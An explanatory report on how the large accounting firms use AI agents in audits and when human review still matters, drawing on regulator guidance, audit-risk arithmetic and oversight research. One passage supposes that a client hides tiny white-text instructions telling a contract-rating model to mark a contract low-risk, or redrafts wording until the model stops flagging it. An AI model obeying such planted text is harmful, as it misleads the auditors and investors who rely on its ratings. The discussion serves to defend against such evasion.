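# Human Oversight of AI in Auditing and Compliance: Where Experts Are Still Needed and What the Evidence Shows

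## What auditors and compliance staff do, and what AI now does for them

An audit independently examines a company's accounts or controls and ends in a signed opinion that other people rely on. Compliance work is what an organization does to follow laws and standards and to show that it does. Both involve a lot of comparing, such as checking an invoice against a payment or a contract against a rule, and somebody then has to decide what a mismatch means. Software has helped with the comparing for decades. In the past few years, the large accounting firms have added generative AI and then AI agents, which now do part of the reading, drafting and testing that junior accountants used to do by hand.

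### Who does the work and who relies on it

External auditors work for an accounting firm outside the company. Each year they examine the company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to change a reader's decision. Shareholders and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. The "Big Four" international networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most of the world's large listed companies.

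A company's management prepares its accounts, and the company pays the firm that examines them. This is awkward because outsiders can rely on the audit opinion only if the auditor has no stake in the result. Professional rules therefore restrict auditors from holding shares in a client, keeping the books they will later examine or making management decisions. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, warned in November 2026 that firms might compromise their independence by using insights from AI to advise the companies they audit, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

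Internal auditors work for the organization, usually as employees, and report to its board. They examine whether its controls work. Controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that the person who orders goods may not also approve payment. In the United States, much of this work stems from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires public companies to document and test their financial controls every year, and requires their chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts personally. *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which the average company's Sarbanes-Oxley program took about 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people.

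A compliance department has broader duties than an auditor and issues no opinion. Its staff write policies, train colleagues, watch for breaches and report to the authorities. At a bank, they check who the customers are, screen payments against sanctions lists and report suspicious transfers. Regulators rely on those reports, and the bank's directors rely on the department to make sure the bank follows the rules. Customers sometimes want outside proof too, so a company that stores other firms' data will often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how well it protects that data.

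### One audit from start to signature

An audit of a hypothetical wholesaler that issued 40,000 sales invoices last year starts with risk assessment, in which the auditors identify where the accounts could be materially wrong. They read board minutes and last year's audit file, interview staff, and learn that the sales director's bonus depends on annual revenue. This gives the director a motive to book January's sales in December, so the auditors make revenue recorded near the year end their top priority.

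The team then decides how much testing each risk deserves. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, and textbooks break it into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Suppose the team puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and will accept an audit risk of 4%. Its tests can then have at most a 10% chance of missing a material error, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. In practice, many teams write "high" or "low" instead of percentages, but they apply the same logic and test more when controls are weak.

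Testing produces audit evidence, the information an auditor relies on, which must be sufficient in amount and appropriate in quality. A letter that a bank sends straight to the auditor is better evidence of a cash balance than a printout from the client. Some tests examine controls, such as whether a second person approved payments. Others, which auditors call substantive tests, examine the figures. Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from April 2026, describes the traditional method for payroll, expenses and other routine items. Auditors pulled a limited sample, copied the data into a spreadsheet, applied the guidelines and marked each item pass or fail.

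When an item fails a test, the auditor has to find out why. A misdated invoice may be a typing error, or someone may have changed the date to increase the sales director's bonus. Professional skepticism, the auditor's duty to question evidence and management's explanations, matters most at this point, because accepting a plausible excuse would let the team finish sooner. Senior staff review the working papers, the written record of what the team did and found. Others carry out the "tie-out", matching each figure in the financial statements to its supporting records. Finally, a partner signs the audit opinion and is responsible for it, regardless of what software did the testing.

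A bad audit may come to light later if the company has to correct accounts it has already published. Researchers often use these corrections, called restatements, as a sign of a poor audit. Regulators also inspect selected audits and may find that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion. This finding is called an inspection deficiency, and it can occur even when the accounts were right.

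### Four kinds of tool

"AI" in an audit firm's brochure can mean several different things. The oldest is software that applies fixed rules, which is hardly AI. A programmer writes a condition, and the software lists every record that meets it. An auditor might search for invoices that the company paid twice. A US bank's software picks out cash transactions above $10,000, which the bank must report to the government. Anyone can see why a rule flagged an item, but a rule catches only what its writer foresaw, and a fraudster who knows the threshold can stay below it.

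Machine learning replaces the written condition with a pattern that software derives from past data. Auditors use it to rank journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's books, by how unusual they are. An entry posted late at night that links two accounts rarely seen together would score high. Bank compliance teams use the same approach to score customers' payments for signs of money laundering. A high score is only a reason to investigate, because some flagged items are legitimate (false alarms). A fraud that resembles ordinary business may also get a low score and go undetected (a miss).

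Generative AI reads and writes text. According to International Accounting Bulletin, KPMG built an assistant that reviews documents such as meeting minutes for accounting and financial risks. A compliance officer can use a similar system to draft the narrative part of a suspicious-transaction report from the case file. The typical error is a fluent sentence that the source documents don't support, so a reviewer has to check the draft against them.

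Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy. Sibayan (2025), in *KPMG Further Integrates AI Agents Into Its Audit Platform Clara*, describes agents as programs that collect data and make decisions to reach a set goal. In an audit, an agent might select transactions, request the supporting documents, compare the two and write up the result. In compliance, an agent could check the list of people who left the company against the list of active logins and record a failed control for anyone who appears on both. Because each step depends on the one before, an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong without producing an obvious error.

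These kinds of tools overlap in practice. An agent may run a fixed rule, pass the results to a machine-learning model and use a language model to write them up.

### What the four largest firms use, test and promise

The firms are enthusiastic when they announce their tools, but they describe what the tools will do, so it helps to distinguish among tools in daily use, tools being piloted, and tools that are only planned.

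Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025) describes how all of the Big Four firms were using generative AI for fairly basic tasks by October 2025. EY's auditors could query a library of technical guidance and get help with the tie-out. Deloitte's used AI to draft accounting memos. PwC had introduced a planning tool that pulled in records from the previous audit and updated the client's risks. KPMG had announced a slightly more ambitious step, adding AI agents to Clara, the audit platform that more than 95,000 of its auditors use (KPMG, 2025). Its systems also helped auditors refine risk assessments, design tests and improve documentation, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026).

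EY announced the largest rollout on April 7, 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network*). It put AI agents into Canvas, a platform that 130,000 staff use on about 160,000 audits a year and that processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries annually (EY, 2026). The company described AI as embedded in "all phases" of the audit and expected it to support all end-to-end activities by 2028.

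EY published those numbers, which describe the platform, on the day it launched the agents, so they cannot measure how much work the agents do. The business journalist Alkan gives a more modest picture, in which the agents helped to assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions with references to sources. Much of what EY first deployed was help with running an audit. Later in 2026, EY planned to add agents that prepare working papers and do the harder work of gathering evidence.

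In June, Deloitte linked its existing and new AI agents in Omnia, the platform for its nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff (Deloitte, 2026). According to Consulting.ca's *Deloitte upgrades its Omnia audit platform* (2026), the agents identify possible risk factors, answer questions in real time, extract data and analyze evidence. Deloitte has been more cautious in public than its rivals and presents agents as an aid to the auditor.

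PwC's best-documented tool is Evidence Match, which compares information in two sets of records and leaves the differences for auditors to resolve. Controllers Council reported that in April 2026 it could process 30 types of client document, up from only basic PDFs six months earlier. PwC was also testing AI agents on harder tasks, such as checking whether drug companies had correctly recorded revenue affected by rebates.

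Some sources have reported the company's larger promise with more certainty than PwC's own executive expressed. In October 2025 Shawn Panson, who leads the change at PwC's US audit practice, told reporters that an AI-integrated process covering the whole audit would be in place for calendar 2026 audits. CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's 'next generation' audit* quotes him adding, "That's our hope." Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year* presented the same plan as on track, and Alkan later cited it as evidence that the industry had left the pilot phase. Auditors will sign most opinions on 2026 accounts in 2027, so nobody can yet confirm whether PwC met its goal. In October 2025, PwC Australia (2025) had begun moving clients to the new platform, but only as part of a global pilot.

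Of the four firms, KPMG has publicly described the most ambitious pilot. In 2026 its UK firm set more than 100 agents to work on the accounts of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized London-listed companies, while a human team carried out the normal audit. Two partners, a director and other staff had spent four months building the system. The agents worked through every phase of the audit and drafted preliminary conclusions, but KPMG did not use them to sign off the accounts.

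KPMG's head of audit, Cath Burnet, said the AI audit matched the normal one "in most cases" and that the agents went deeper in places and asked better questions, according to *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026). But KPMG was judging its own product, and the trial covered only one company. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) is perhaps more informative because it describes what people did during the trial. It reports that staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits when needed, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. They also stepped in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's records. KPMG plans up to 20 more such trials, on larger audits, but Burnet cautioned that few companies have clean enough data for AI on this scale. PwC has also run full-process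 AI audits alongside human ones, according to Daily Pioneer.

KPMG scheduled a summer 2026 pilot of "orchestration agents", which choose and direct other agents, for work on physical assets and revenue in ordinary audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026). It planned to use them fully on certain tests in 2027. A company presentation showed routine testing with no human team within two or three years, though people would still review the tests, collect data and assess risk. In November 2026 KPMG's US firm launched a new version of its audit platform, with agents inside individual audit procedures, and plans to use it in all private company audits from 2027, as Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US*. Leaders at some of the Big Four expect agents to contribute 20% to 30% of a typical audit by 2029,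 which would still leave most of the work to people.

Companies' own staff are much further behind in using AI. In the May 2026 Deloitte survey that Grigera Naón cites, 4% of companies used AI to test their Sarbanes-Oxley controls, and 58% planned to. Some have started by buying from specialists such as Petual, a San Francisco start-up that sells software for this testing and has more than 50 public companies as customers. PwC's *The end of traditional internal audit* promotes AI agents to internal audit departments as "digital teammates".

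### From samples to whole populations

Auditors sample because they have never had time to check everything. EY's figures of 1.4 trillion lines across 160,000 audits work out to nearly nine million lines per audit on average. Software can read all of them, and the firms regard this as the main change in method. "With AI we can test the complete [data] population," Burnet told Ingham, where "population" means every item of a given kind.

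We can calculate the gain for the wholesaler above. Suppose 400 of its 40,000 invoices, or 1%, are wrong, and the auditors check 60 at random. The chance that they find at least one bad invoice is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. They would need to check about 300 to raise that to 95%. If the problem is a single forged invoice, a sample of 60 has a 0.15% chance of including it. Auditors improve these odds by picking large or odd items, but a careful fraudster will keep forged invoices small and ordinary.

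Testing all 40,000 invoices removes the risk that a sample will miss the faulty ones, but the software can still test only what is in the data. It can establish that each invoice agrees with an order, a delivery note and a payment. If the sales director forged all of those documents, they will still agree. The software also won't find a debt that the company never recorded by testing every recorded debt, so auditors have to look for it elsewhere, for instance in later payments. A reader commenting on Going Concern's *KPMG Plans to Hand Routine Testing Off to AI* wrote that a good deal of testing involves signatures on paper and physical observation, which somebody will still have to do.

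Whole-population testing also changes which part of the auditor's work is hard. If a tool wrongly flags only 1% of the sound invoices, the team has almost 400 false alarms to clear on top of any real errors. The auditor must now decide which of several hundred flags to investigate closely and whether the tool's settings were sensible, whereas the hard part with a sample was judging what a few failures implied about the unchecked items.

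### What "human in the loop" can mean

All four firms promise that people will stay in charge. The usual phrase for this is "human in the loop", which means that a person directs, authorizes or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs. KPMG used the phrase about its agents in 2025, and PwC Australia's *AI-native audit* describes the firm's auditors as "fully in the loop". The phrase doesn't specify how much these people actually look at, and there are at least three answers.

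A person may review each output. In a process EY was piloting in April 2026, its agents select data and request supporting documents, the client's agents send them, and EY's agents prepare working papers for people to review. Reviewing every paper gives people a chance to catch each error, but it uses up a good part of the time the agents saved.

Approval at set points requires less human involvement. The system works on its own between these points, and at each one a person decides whether it may continue. An audit manager could approve the testing plan, then the list of exceptions, then the conclusion, without opening any of the thousands of matches in between. But the manager would not see an invoice that the software wrongly passed, because it would not be on the list of exceptions.

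A person who supervises a whole process is further removed from individual items. The supervisor sets limits, watches error rates, inspects a selection of outputs and can stop the system. KPMG's orchestration agents are a step towards this because they pass work from one agent to another, which people at the firm had been doing. This kind of supervision needs good monitoring tools. KPMG's trial system kept a timestamped log of every interaction, and EY tests its tools before release and then monitors them for "model drift", a gradual change in how a model behaves. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that the question is now both whether one output is reliable and whether people sufficiently control the entire process.

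A firm can combine these arrangements, for example using close review for revenue and general supervision for expense claims. All of them depend on how the person overseeing the machine treats its output, and people can err in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An auditor who has read 200 correct working papers in a row may only skim the next one. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice more than the same advice from a person. An auditor might dismiss a software warning about December revenue but call the client at once if a colleague raised the same concern.

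## The arguments for keeping human experts, and the replies

The firms that are automating audits fastest also insist that people must stay in charge. KPMG's Cath Burnet called human involvement "critical" in the firm's trial of a full AI audit, as Umesh reported in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (2026). People may agree with her for different reasons. Some think that today's tools make mistakes an expert would catch, a reason that gets weaker as AI improves. Others would want a person to sign the opinion even if the tools made no mistakes.

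### Someone must be answerable

A lender trusts an audit opinion partly because a partner who signs carelessly may face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a license. Software faces none of these penalties, and a lender could not recover losses from it. The threat of penalties also gives partners a reason to examine the work closely before they sign. A partner can also explain under questioning why the team believed a doubtful story. In *The most useful question about AI in audit*, Schindler (2026) takes the related view that auditors can defend their work only if they know when a person should take over from the AI.

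This is a good argument for making someone liable, but it doesn't show that the liable party has to check the work. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes that a robot fitted, and nobody expects its directors to inspect each car. A law could make an accounting firm pay whenever its software approved a material misstatement. The firm would have a strong incentive to buy good software and test it thoroughly, and it might or might not decide that human review was worth the cost.

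Human oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. Green (2021) argues that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms do, because the blame shifts to frontline staff. The same could happen at an audit firm. A junior accountant might approve 300 AI-written working papers in a day, using a tool and working at a pace that the firm chose, and then take the blame for the one that was wrong.

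Holding a person responsible helps only if that person has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. A partner who can order more tests or refuse to sign has at least the authority, but a junior accountant may have none of the three. So the argument supports keeping the partner's signature more strongly than it supports keeping the layers of review beneath it.

### Estimates and unclear rules need judgment

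A bank's accounts include an estimate of how many of its loans won't be repaid. No document contains the right answer, because it depends on defaults that haven't happened yet, and two competent auditors may accept different figures. Accounting rules can leave similar room for disagreement. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine together with five years of maintenance for £1 million. If the machine and the maintenance are separate promises, the company might record £700,000 of revenue at once and spread the rest over five years, but if they are a single promise, it may have to spread the whole sum. The rules give criteria for deciding, but somebody has to apply them to the contract.

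Defenders of human judgment can argue that software learns from past answers only where people agree on which were right, and that experts often disagree about cases like these. KPMG's trial, in which an agent failed to match regulations with company records, slightly supports this argument.

The reply is that AI can do a task well even if the task requires judgment. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI is already used in the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. Many estimates can also eventually be checked against actual outcomes. A bank can compare last year's forecast of bad loans with this year's defaults, whether a model or an expert made the forecast.

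The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) seems willing to let software make some of these judgments. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that uses a language model to evaluate a client's sales contracts, including whether the promises in them are distinct. The tool refers uncertain cases to an auditor, and by default nobody reviews its ratings individually. However, the tool only selects which contracts the auditors will test, and the auditors still check whether the company recorded the revenue correctly.

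Referring cases to an auditor works only if the model can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong. The FRC warns that a tool's output may sound confident even when it is wrong, and a confident mistake would never be referred to the auditor.

The argument that auditing needs human judgment has lost some of its force. It is now most convincing where several answers are defensible and the choice between them affects who gains. For example, a cautious estimate of bad loans lowers this year's profit and perhaps the executives' bonuses, while an optimistic one leaves next year's shareholders to take the loss. The evidence may support both estimates, so a better forecast would narrow the dispute but wouldn't settle how much optimism an auditor should tolerate.

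### Some evidence lies outside the data

An auditor who visits a warehouse may notice that the boxes at the back are empty. A clerk may mention that the finance director told everyone to hold customer returns until January. Neither fact appears in the company's books, so even an accurate tool will miss both if it analyzes only the books.

Motives often don't appear in the books either, and auditors need to understand them to look for fraud. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC, the US securities regulator, says that auditors should not focus so much on the risk of error that they overlook the risk of fraud. It considers it critical that they think about how management could commit or conceal fraud. Auditors need some imagination about people to do this, and hearing a sales director worry about a bonus, for example, can show them where to look.

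One reply is that more of what auditors learn in person is becoming available as data. A company can film its stock count, and a bank can send balances straight to the auditor's software. Listed companies usually publish how their executives earn bonuses, so a tool could identify the sales director's incentive without an interview. If the tool also analyzed two years of company emails, it might reveal more about motives than an auditor would learn in an hour's interview. Auditors can also misread people, for example by taking a clerk's ordinary nervousness as a sign of wrongdoing.

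But the client controls much of what enters the data. Its staff decide where to point the camera and which conversations to have by email. A surprise visit provides good evidence because the company did not choose what the auditor would see. A recording made by the company lacks that advantage, even if software analyzes it perfectly. At present, getting evidence that the client has not selected often means sending a person. A future audit firm might use its own sensors and drones instead, since the auditor would still choose where to look.

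### Companies can learn to fool a known tool

The FRC's hypothetical contract tool treats terms such as "bonus", "contingent payment" and "refund" as warning signs. A client that knew this could promise its customers a refund but call it a "year-end alignment credit". Auditors ask questions about the contracts that the tool selects, so over several years the client's staff could work out which wordings attract attention. They could also buy a similar model and redraft a contract until the model no longer flagged it. A more brazen client might hide an instruction in tiny white type for the model to rate the contract as low-risk.

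People are predictable too. If an audit team always examines invoices above £50,000, the client's staff will notice, and someone who wants to hide a payment can split it into two of £30,000. In some ways a tool is harder to evade. The FRC's hypothetical firm tells its model that contracts may use different terms for the same thing, and tests it on contracts that do. A language model can often recognize a refund under another name, which a simple word search cannot. The firm can also keep its settings secret, change them every year and add some contracts at random.

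Random selection is perhaps the best of these defenses, because it gives the client no pattern to learn, and it doesn't need a human expert. The argument therefore shows that an audit should be hard to predict. An experienced auditor acting on hunches can also make an audit less predictable, but this is expensive, and hunches follow patterns too.

### One model used everywhere repeats its mistakes

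EY runs about 160,000 audits a year on one platform. If the same model did the same job in all of them, every audit would share its blind spots.

Suppose that 1,000 companies adopt the same misleading way of recording a new kind of lease, and that an audit has a 10% chance of missing it. If 1,000 separate teams make their mistakes independently, they miss about 100 cases and catch the other 900, so the profession soon learns of the problem. Now suppose that a single model does all the audits and has a 10% chance of being unable to detect the practice. The average number of misses is still 100, but the model catches either every case or none. If it catches none, there is no other team to report the problem.

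Human auditors are less independent of one another than in this example. Staff at the Big Four learn the same standards and follow firm-wide methods, so they may share blind spots too. A mistake in a shared model is also easier to correct once somebody finds it. The firm can update the model for every audit, while retraining 100,000 people would take months and some would forget the correction.

Using more than one model may help find errors. The FRC points out that different language models may have different capabilities and biases, so one can identify problems that another missed. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. Two models that learned from much the same text may well make the same mistake about a lease, and the second would then add little beyond reassurance. A human reviewer could add a different point of view, but only by examining the lease afresh, since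 a reviewer who starts from the model's conclusion may adopt it.

### The case for more automation

The arguments so far compare software with an attentive and independent expert, but real auditors get tired. In the evening, close to a reporting deadline, an auditor is likely to read the two-hundredth invoice less carefully than the first. The sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, states that an auditor may fail to recognize a misstatement in a document they have examined, and that testing every item would not help in that case (*AS 2315*).

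People also sample, mainly to save effort. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the time and cost of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the saving does not justify the uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data." That was seldom practical when people had to read everything themselves. Once software can read 40,000 invoices overnight, the justification for checking only 60 looks rather weak.

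Because the client pays for the audit, a partner who wants to keep the account may be slow to call a figure wrong. An AI tool applies the same test regardless of whether the contract will be renewed or how friendly the finance director is.

Defenders of experts reply that software may not tire, but it can misread invoices for other reasons, and may make the same mistake on the first invoice as on the two-hundredth. A tool that reads every record can also run the wrong test. As the PCAOB notes, asking customers to confirm recorded debts will not reveal unrecorded ones. A person or another program has to identify shipping records as a source that might show the missing sales.

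The FRC cautions that an AI procedure covering a whole population may also give less conclusive evidence about any single item than traditional testing would. Matching 40,000 invoices to the client's own delivery notes gives weaker evidence about each sale than asking 60 customers whether their goods arrived, because the customers' answers are much harder for the client to fake.

Automation may only change where client pressure takes effect. A partner who would once have excused a suspicious invoice could instead raise the score at which the tool flags one, and the tool would then apply that lenient setting to every invoice. However, changing a setting can leave a record, which deciding not to ask an awkward question rarely does. *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality* (Rapps, 2026) suggests that the profession's distrust of AI may lead to a higher standard of transparency across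 the whole audit. If firms have to show how the software reached a conclusion, readers may start to ask how the human auditors reached theirs.

Cost also matters. Kobie reported that, according to Burnet, KPMG's system could not yet scale to thousands of audits, so the choice for most audits today is how many tools to give the people doing them.

### How much a reviewer lowers audit risk

A firm that already has a fairly good tool can use the audit risk formula from the wholesaler's audit (inherent risk × control risk × detection risk) to work out what a human reviewer would add.

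The formula simplifies the official standard. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) describes audit risk as "a function of" the risk of material misstatement and detection risk, but doesn't tell auditors to multiply percentages. It says detection risk depends on how effective a procedure is and how carefully the auditor applies it. The quality of a tool and the care of the person using it therefore both affect detection risk.

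If inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5, as before, but the firm accepts an audit risk of 0.05, then detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the audit may miss up to 12.5% of material misstatements.

If the tool misses 10% of misstatements, the audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4%, which meets the target without a reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the items the tool flagged can't lower the 10% miss rate, because the missed misstatements aren't among those items. A reviewer who searches the records independently and finds 60% of what the tool missed lowers the rate to 4%. One who looks at the same records but mostly trusts the tool, and finds only 10% of what it missed, lowers the rate to 9%. Review matters more if the tool misses 20%, because the tool then fails the target by itself.

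| Reviewer | Missed, if the tool misses 10% | Audit risk | Missed, if the tool misses 20% | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only flagged items | 10% | 4.0% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Mostly trusts the tool | 9% | 3.6% | 18% | 7.2% |
| Searches independently | 4% | 1.6% | 8% | 3.2% |

With the weaker tool, only the reviewer who searches independently brings audit risk below 5%, even if the other two work hard and sign every page.

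A reviewer who sees only flagged items can clear false alarms, but can also wrongly dismiss real misstatements. If the better tool correctly flags 90% of misstatements and the reviewer dismisses 5% of those, the share missed rises from 10% to 14.5%. That exceeds the 12.5% limit, which the tool met alone.

The 60% figure for the independent reviewer is probably too high. Misstatements that get past a good tool are likely to be the difficult ones, so a person who would find 60% of all misstatements might find only 20% of these. The total missed would then be 8%. Reviewers add most when their mistakes differ from the tool's, so an expert who calls customers or visits the warehouse may add more than one who rereads the same documents. These percentages are only illustrations, and experiments are needed to show how real reviewers behave.

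### When a tool with more faulty outputs may be acceptable

The FRC uses the idea of total audit risk to argue that it may be appropriate to tolerate a higher risk of deficient outputs from an AI tool if the tool could reduce audit risk much more than the alternatives when it works properly. The expected audit risk would still have to be lower than with other procedures.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose auditors botch 2% of their sample tests, and a well-executed sample still misses 30% of material misstatements because it leaves most items unread. An AI tool that reads everything produces a deficient output 6% of the time, but misses only 5% of misstatements when its output is sound. Assume the worst case, in which a botched test or a deficient output catches nothing. The sample then misses 0.98 × 30% + 2%, or about 31%, and the tool misses 0.94 × 5% + 6%, or about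 11%. A firm that rejected the tool because of its higher error rate would miss about three times as many misstatements.

The argument is logically sound, and it usefully corrects the habit of comparing AI with perfection. It is harder to apply, because a firm needs numbers to make the comparison. The FRC concedes that comparing the persuasiveness of AI outputs and traditional evidence quantitatively may be impossible, and it leaves the comparison to professional judgment. An expert must therefore still decide whether the conditions for relying more on software hold.

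An average failure rate can also be misleading. A 6% rate is much less worrying if the failures are scattered than if the tool always fails on, say, leases. And a rate measured on honest mistakes may not apply to a client who is trying to deceive the tool. A firm that relies on the FRC's argument would need to test for both problems.

The FRC also allows for less human review when a tool has performed consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. On this view, human review is one safeguard among several, and its value depends on how much risk the others leave.

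### When a duty of oversight makes a bad tool acceptable

Green's objection to human oversight is different. It is more that the presence of reviewers changes which tools an institution is willing to adopt than that reviewers add little.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, though the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably. In Green's view, an agency can still cite the human overseer as a safeguard, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed or controversial tool that might not otherwise have been approved. The oversight requirement therefore legitimizes the tool without fixing its faults and gives the public a false sense of security. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green later told the Financial Times that overseers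 often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Requiring human review could make an audit worse. Suppose that, without human review, a firm would reject a tool that misses 20% of misstatements and buy a more expensive one that misses 10%. If a rule then requires a human reviewer, the firm may decide that the cheaper tool is acceptable. But if the reviewer mostly trusts the tool and catches only a tenth of the misstatements it misses, the audit will miss 18% of misstatements instead of 10%.

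One could reply that this depends on the firm making a bad decision, and that a rule could require both a good tool and a reviewer. Auditors may also be better reviewers than many of the officials who oversee government algorithms, because checking other people's work is a large part of their training and a regulator may later inspect what they did. But Green's argument puts the burden of proof on those who rely on the reviewer, and a professional qualification is not evidence that someone can find the errors a particular tool makes.

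Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review that justification democratically, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with approval. The second stage suits government agencies better than private accounting firms, which don't seek public approval for their methods. Firms could easily adopt the first stage. A firm could plant known misstatements in a set of accounts, give its reviewers the tool's output and count how many they find, which would give it a measured figure to replace the invented 60%.

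### What would remain if the tool were flawless

Many objections to AI in auditing concern its current errors. Germer (2026) argues in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* that recent failures to control hallucinations (statements an AI system made up) give weight to concerns about using AI in audits. This is a fair reason for caution with the systems that failed, but the argument weakens if later systems hallucinate less.

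In one sense of "flawless", a tool would read every record it receives without error and draw every conclusion that the records support. This would remove the worry about one model repeating its mistakes, and it would settle unclear rules wherever the facts and criteria pointed to one answer. The argument from missing evidence would still hold in full, because the tool could not detect an empty box in a warehouse that nobody filmed. The argument about deception would hold in part, because a client with a complete and consistent set of forged documents could still deceive the tool.

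A stronger kind of flawless tool would always reach the right opinion, so it would also be able to identify and obtain the evidence it needed. Missing evidence and deception would then no longer be reasons to keep a human expert. Two reasons would remain. Someone would still have to choose between defensible estimates, because no fact makes one of them correct, and there would still be a demand for someone answerable. That person's job would change, because checking the tool's individual conclusions would be pointless and overruling a correct one would do harm. But shareholders could not see for themselves that the tool was flawless, so somebody would have to establish this with evidence that did not come from the tool or its seller, and accept the consequences of being wrong.

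## What the rules require and who answers for errors

Regulators have already decided who must vouch for imperfect AI tools. Some of their rules are binding, and a regulator can fine an auditor who breaks them. Others are advisory, and a firm may take a different approach if it still meets the binding standards. Both kinds set out what regulators expect of people, but neither is evidence that people who comply will catch a tool's errors.

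### Three ways an AI tool can spoil an audit

The FRC's March 2026 guidance, which contains the argument from total audit risk, deals directly with the language models and agents that firms are now introducing. It advises the central teams that build these tools, and it describes many steps that a firm "may" take. But a UK quality standard, ISQM (UK) 1, is binding, and it requires each firm to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that its audits meet professional standards. So a firm that ignored the guidance would need some other way to show that its tools were fit for use.

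The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into deficient output, misused output and non-compliant methods. A summary of board minutes that leaves out a lawsuit is a deficient output. Misuse happens when the output is sound but the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the FRC's example, a tool finds and summarizes the lease clauses in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. A method is non-compliant if the tool works and the auditor follows instructions, but the firm's approach falls short of auditing standards. For example, a firm might treat a match with the client's own delivery notes as strong proof of every sale.

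Checking outputs against their sources helps only with deficient output. It doesn't reveal misuse, because a reviewer who compares the lease summary with the leases will find the summary accurate. It doesn't reveal a faulty method either, because a reviewer who follows the same method will repeat the fault. The FRC suggests addressing misuse through training and review by other members of the audit team. It also suggests that the staff who write the firm's methodology work with the developers from the start to address faulty methods.

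The FRC also explains why language models make errors. It says they reproduce statistical patterns "without true understanding", learn only from their training data, can learn only a finite amount and can consider only a limited amount of text at once. According to the FRC, these limits lead them to invent, omit or distort information, reason badly and contradict themselves. Researchers dispute whether language models understand anything, but an auditor can test a tool for omissions without settling that question. The FRC also describes ways around some of the other limits, such as letting a model look up current documents.

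An agent may carry early mistakes forward, or lose track of its goal as it compresses its instructions to save space. The FRC lists the human in the loop as a risk as well as a safeguard, because people introduce errors too. An auditor might upload last year's memo, and its outdated facts would lead the tool to give weight to the wrong things. Or an auditor might ask a tool to rate a company's controls one by one and add up the results, without asking it to look for a weakness that several controls share. The overall rating could then be too favorable.

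### When testing can replace some of the review

The FRC describes four safeguards against deficient output: good design, certification, staff training and policies, and human review. Designers can split a task into smaller steps, require a citation for every statement, or use a second model to check the first one's output. Certification means testing a tool for a particular use before auditors rely on it, including testing it on unusual cases and for known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Firms usually can't inspect the training data of a model they buy, so these tests matter more than they would for ordinary software. Training covers when to use the tool and how it tends to fail.

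Strong test results can justify less human review of an AI tool. But if staff write their own prompts, central testing reveals less about how the tool will behave, so the firm may need more review.

Two hypothetical tools illustrate the range. The first summarizes the minutes of each board meeting separately, looks for themes across the year and combines the results, citing a numbered passage for each point. The firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, but the auditor must still read all the minutes. The firm considered whether a more complex system might make that reading unnecessary, but it doubted that current models would be consistent enough and thought it more efficient to have people read. Because the auditor reads the minutes too, the firm can accept more errors from the tool when certifying it.

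The other is the contract tool from the earlier discussion of judgment, whose ratings nobody checks one by one. Its testing is more demanding. The firm tests each prompt separately and includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model refers them to a person. In use, auditors check that the selection of contracts fits what they know about the company, and watch for signs that the tool has missed risky ones. The FRC reasons that performance in testing is a good proxy for performance in use, because no reviewer corrects individual ratings.

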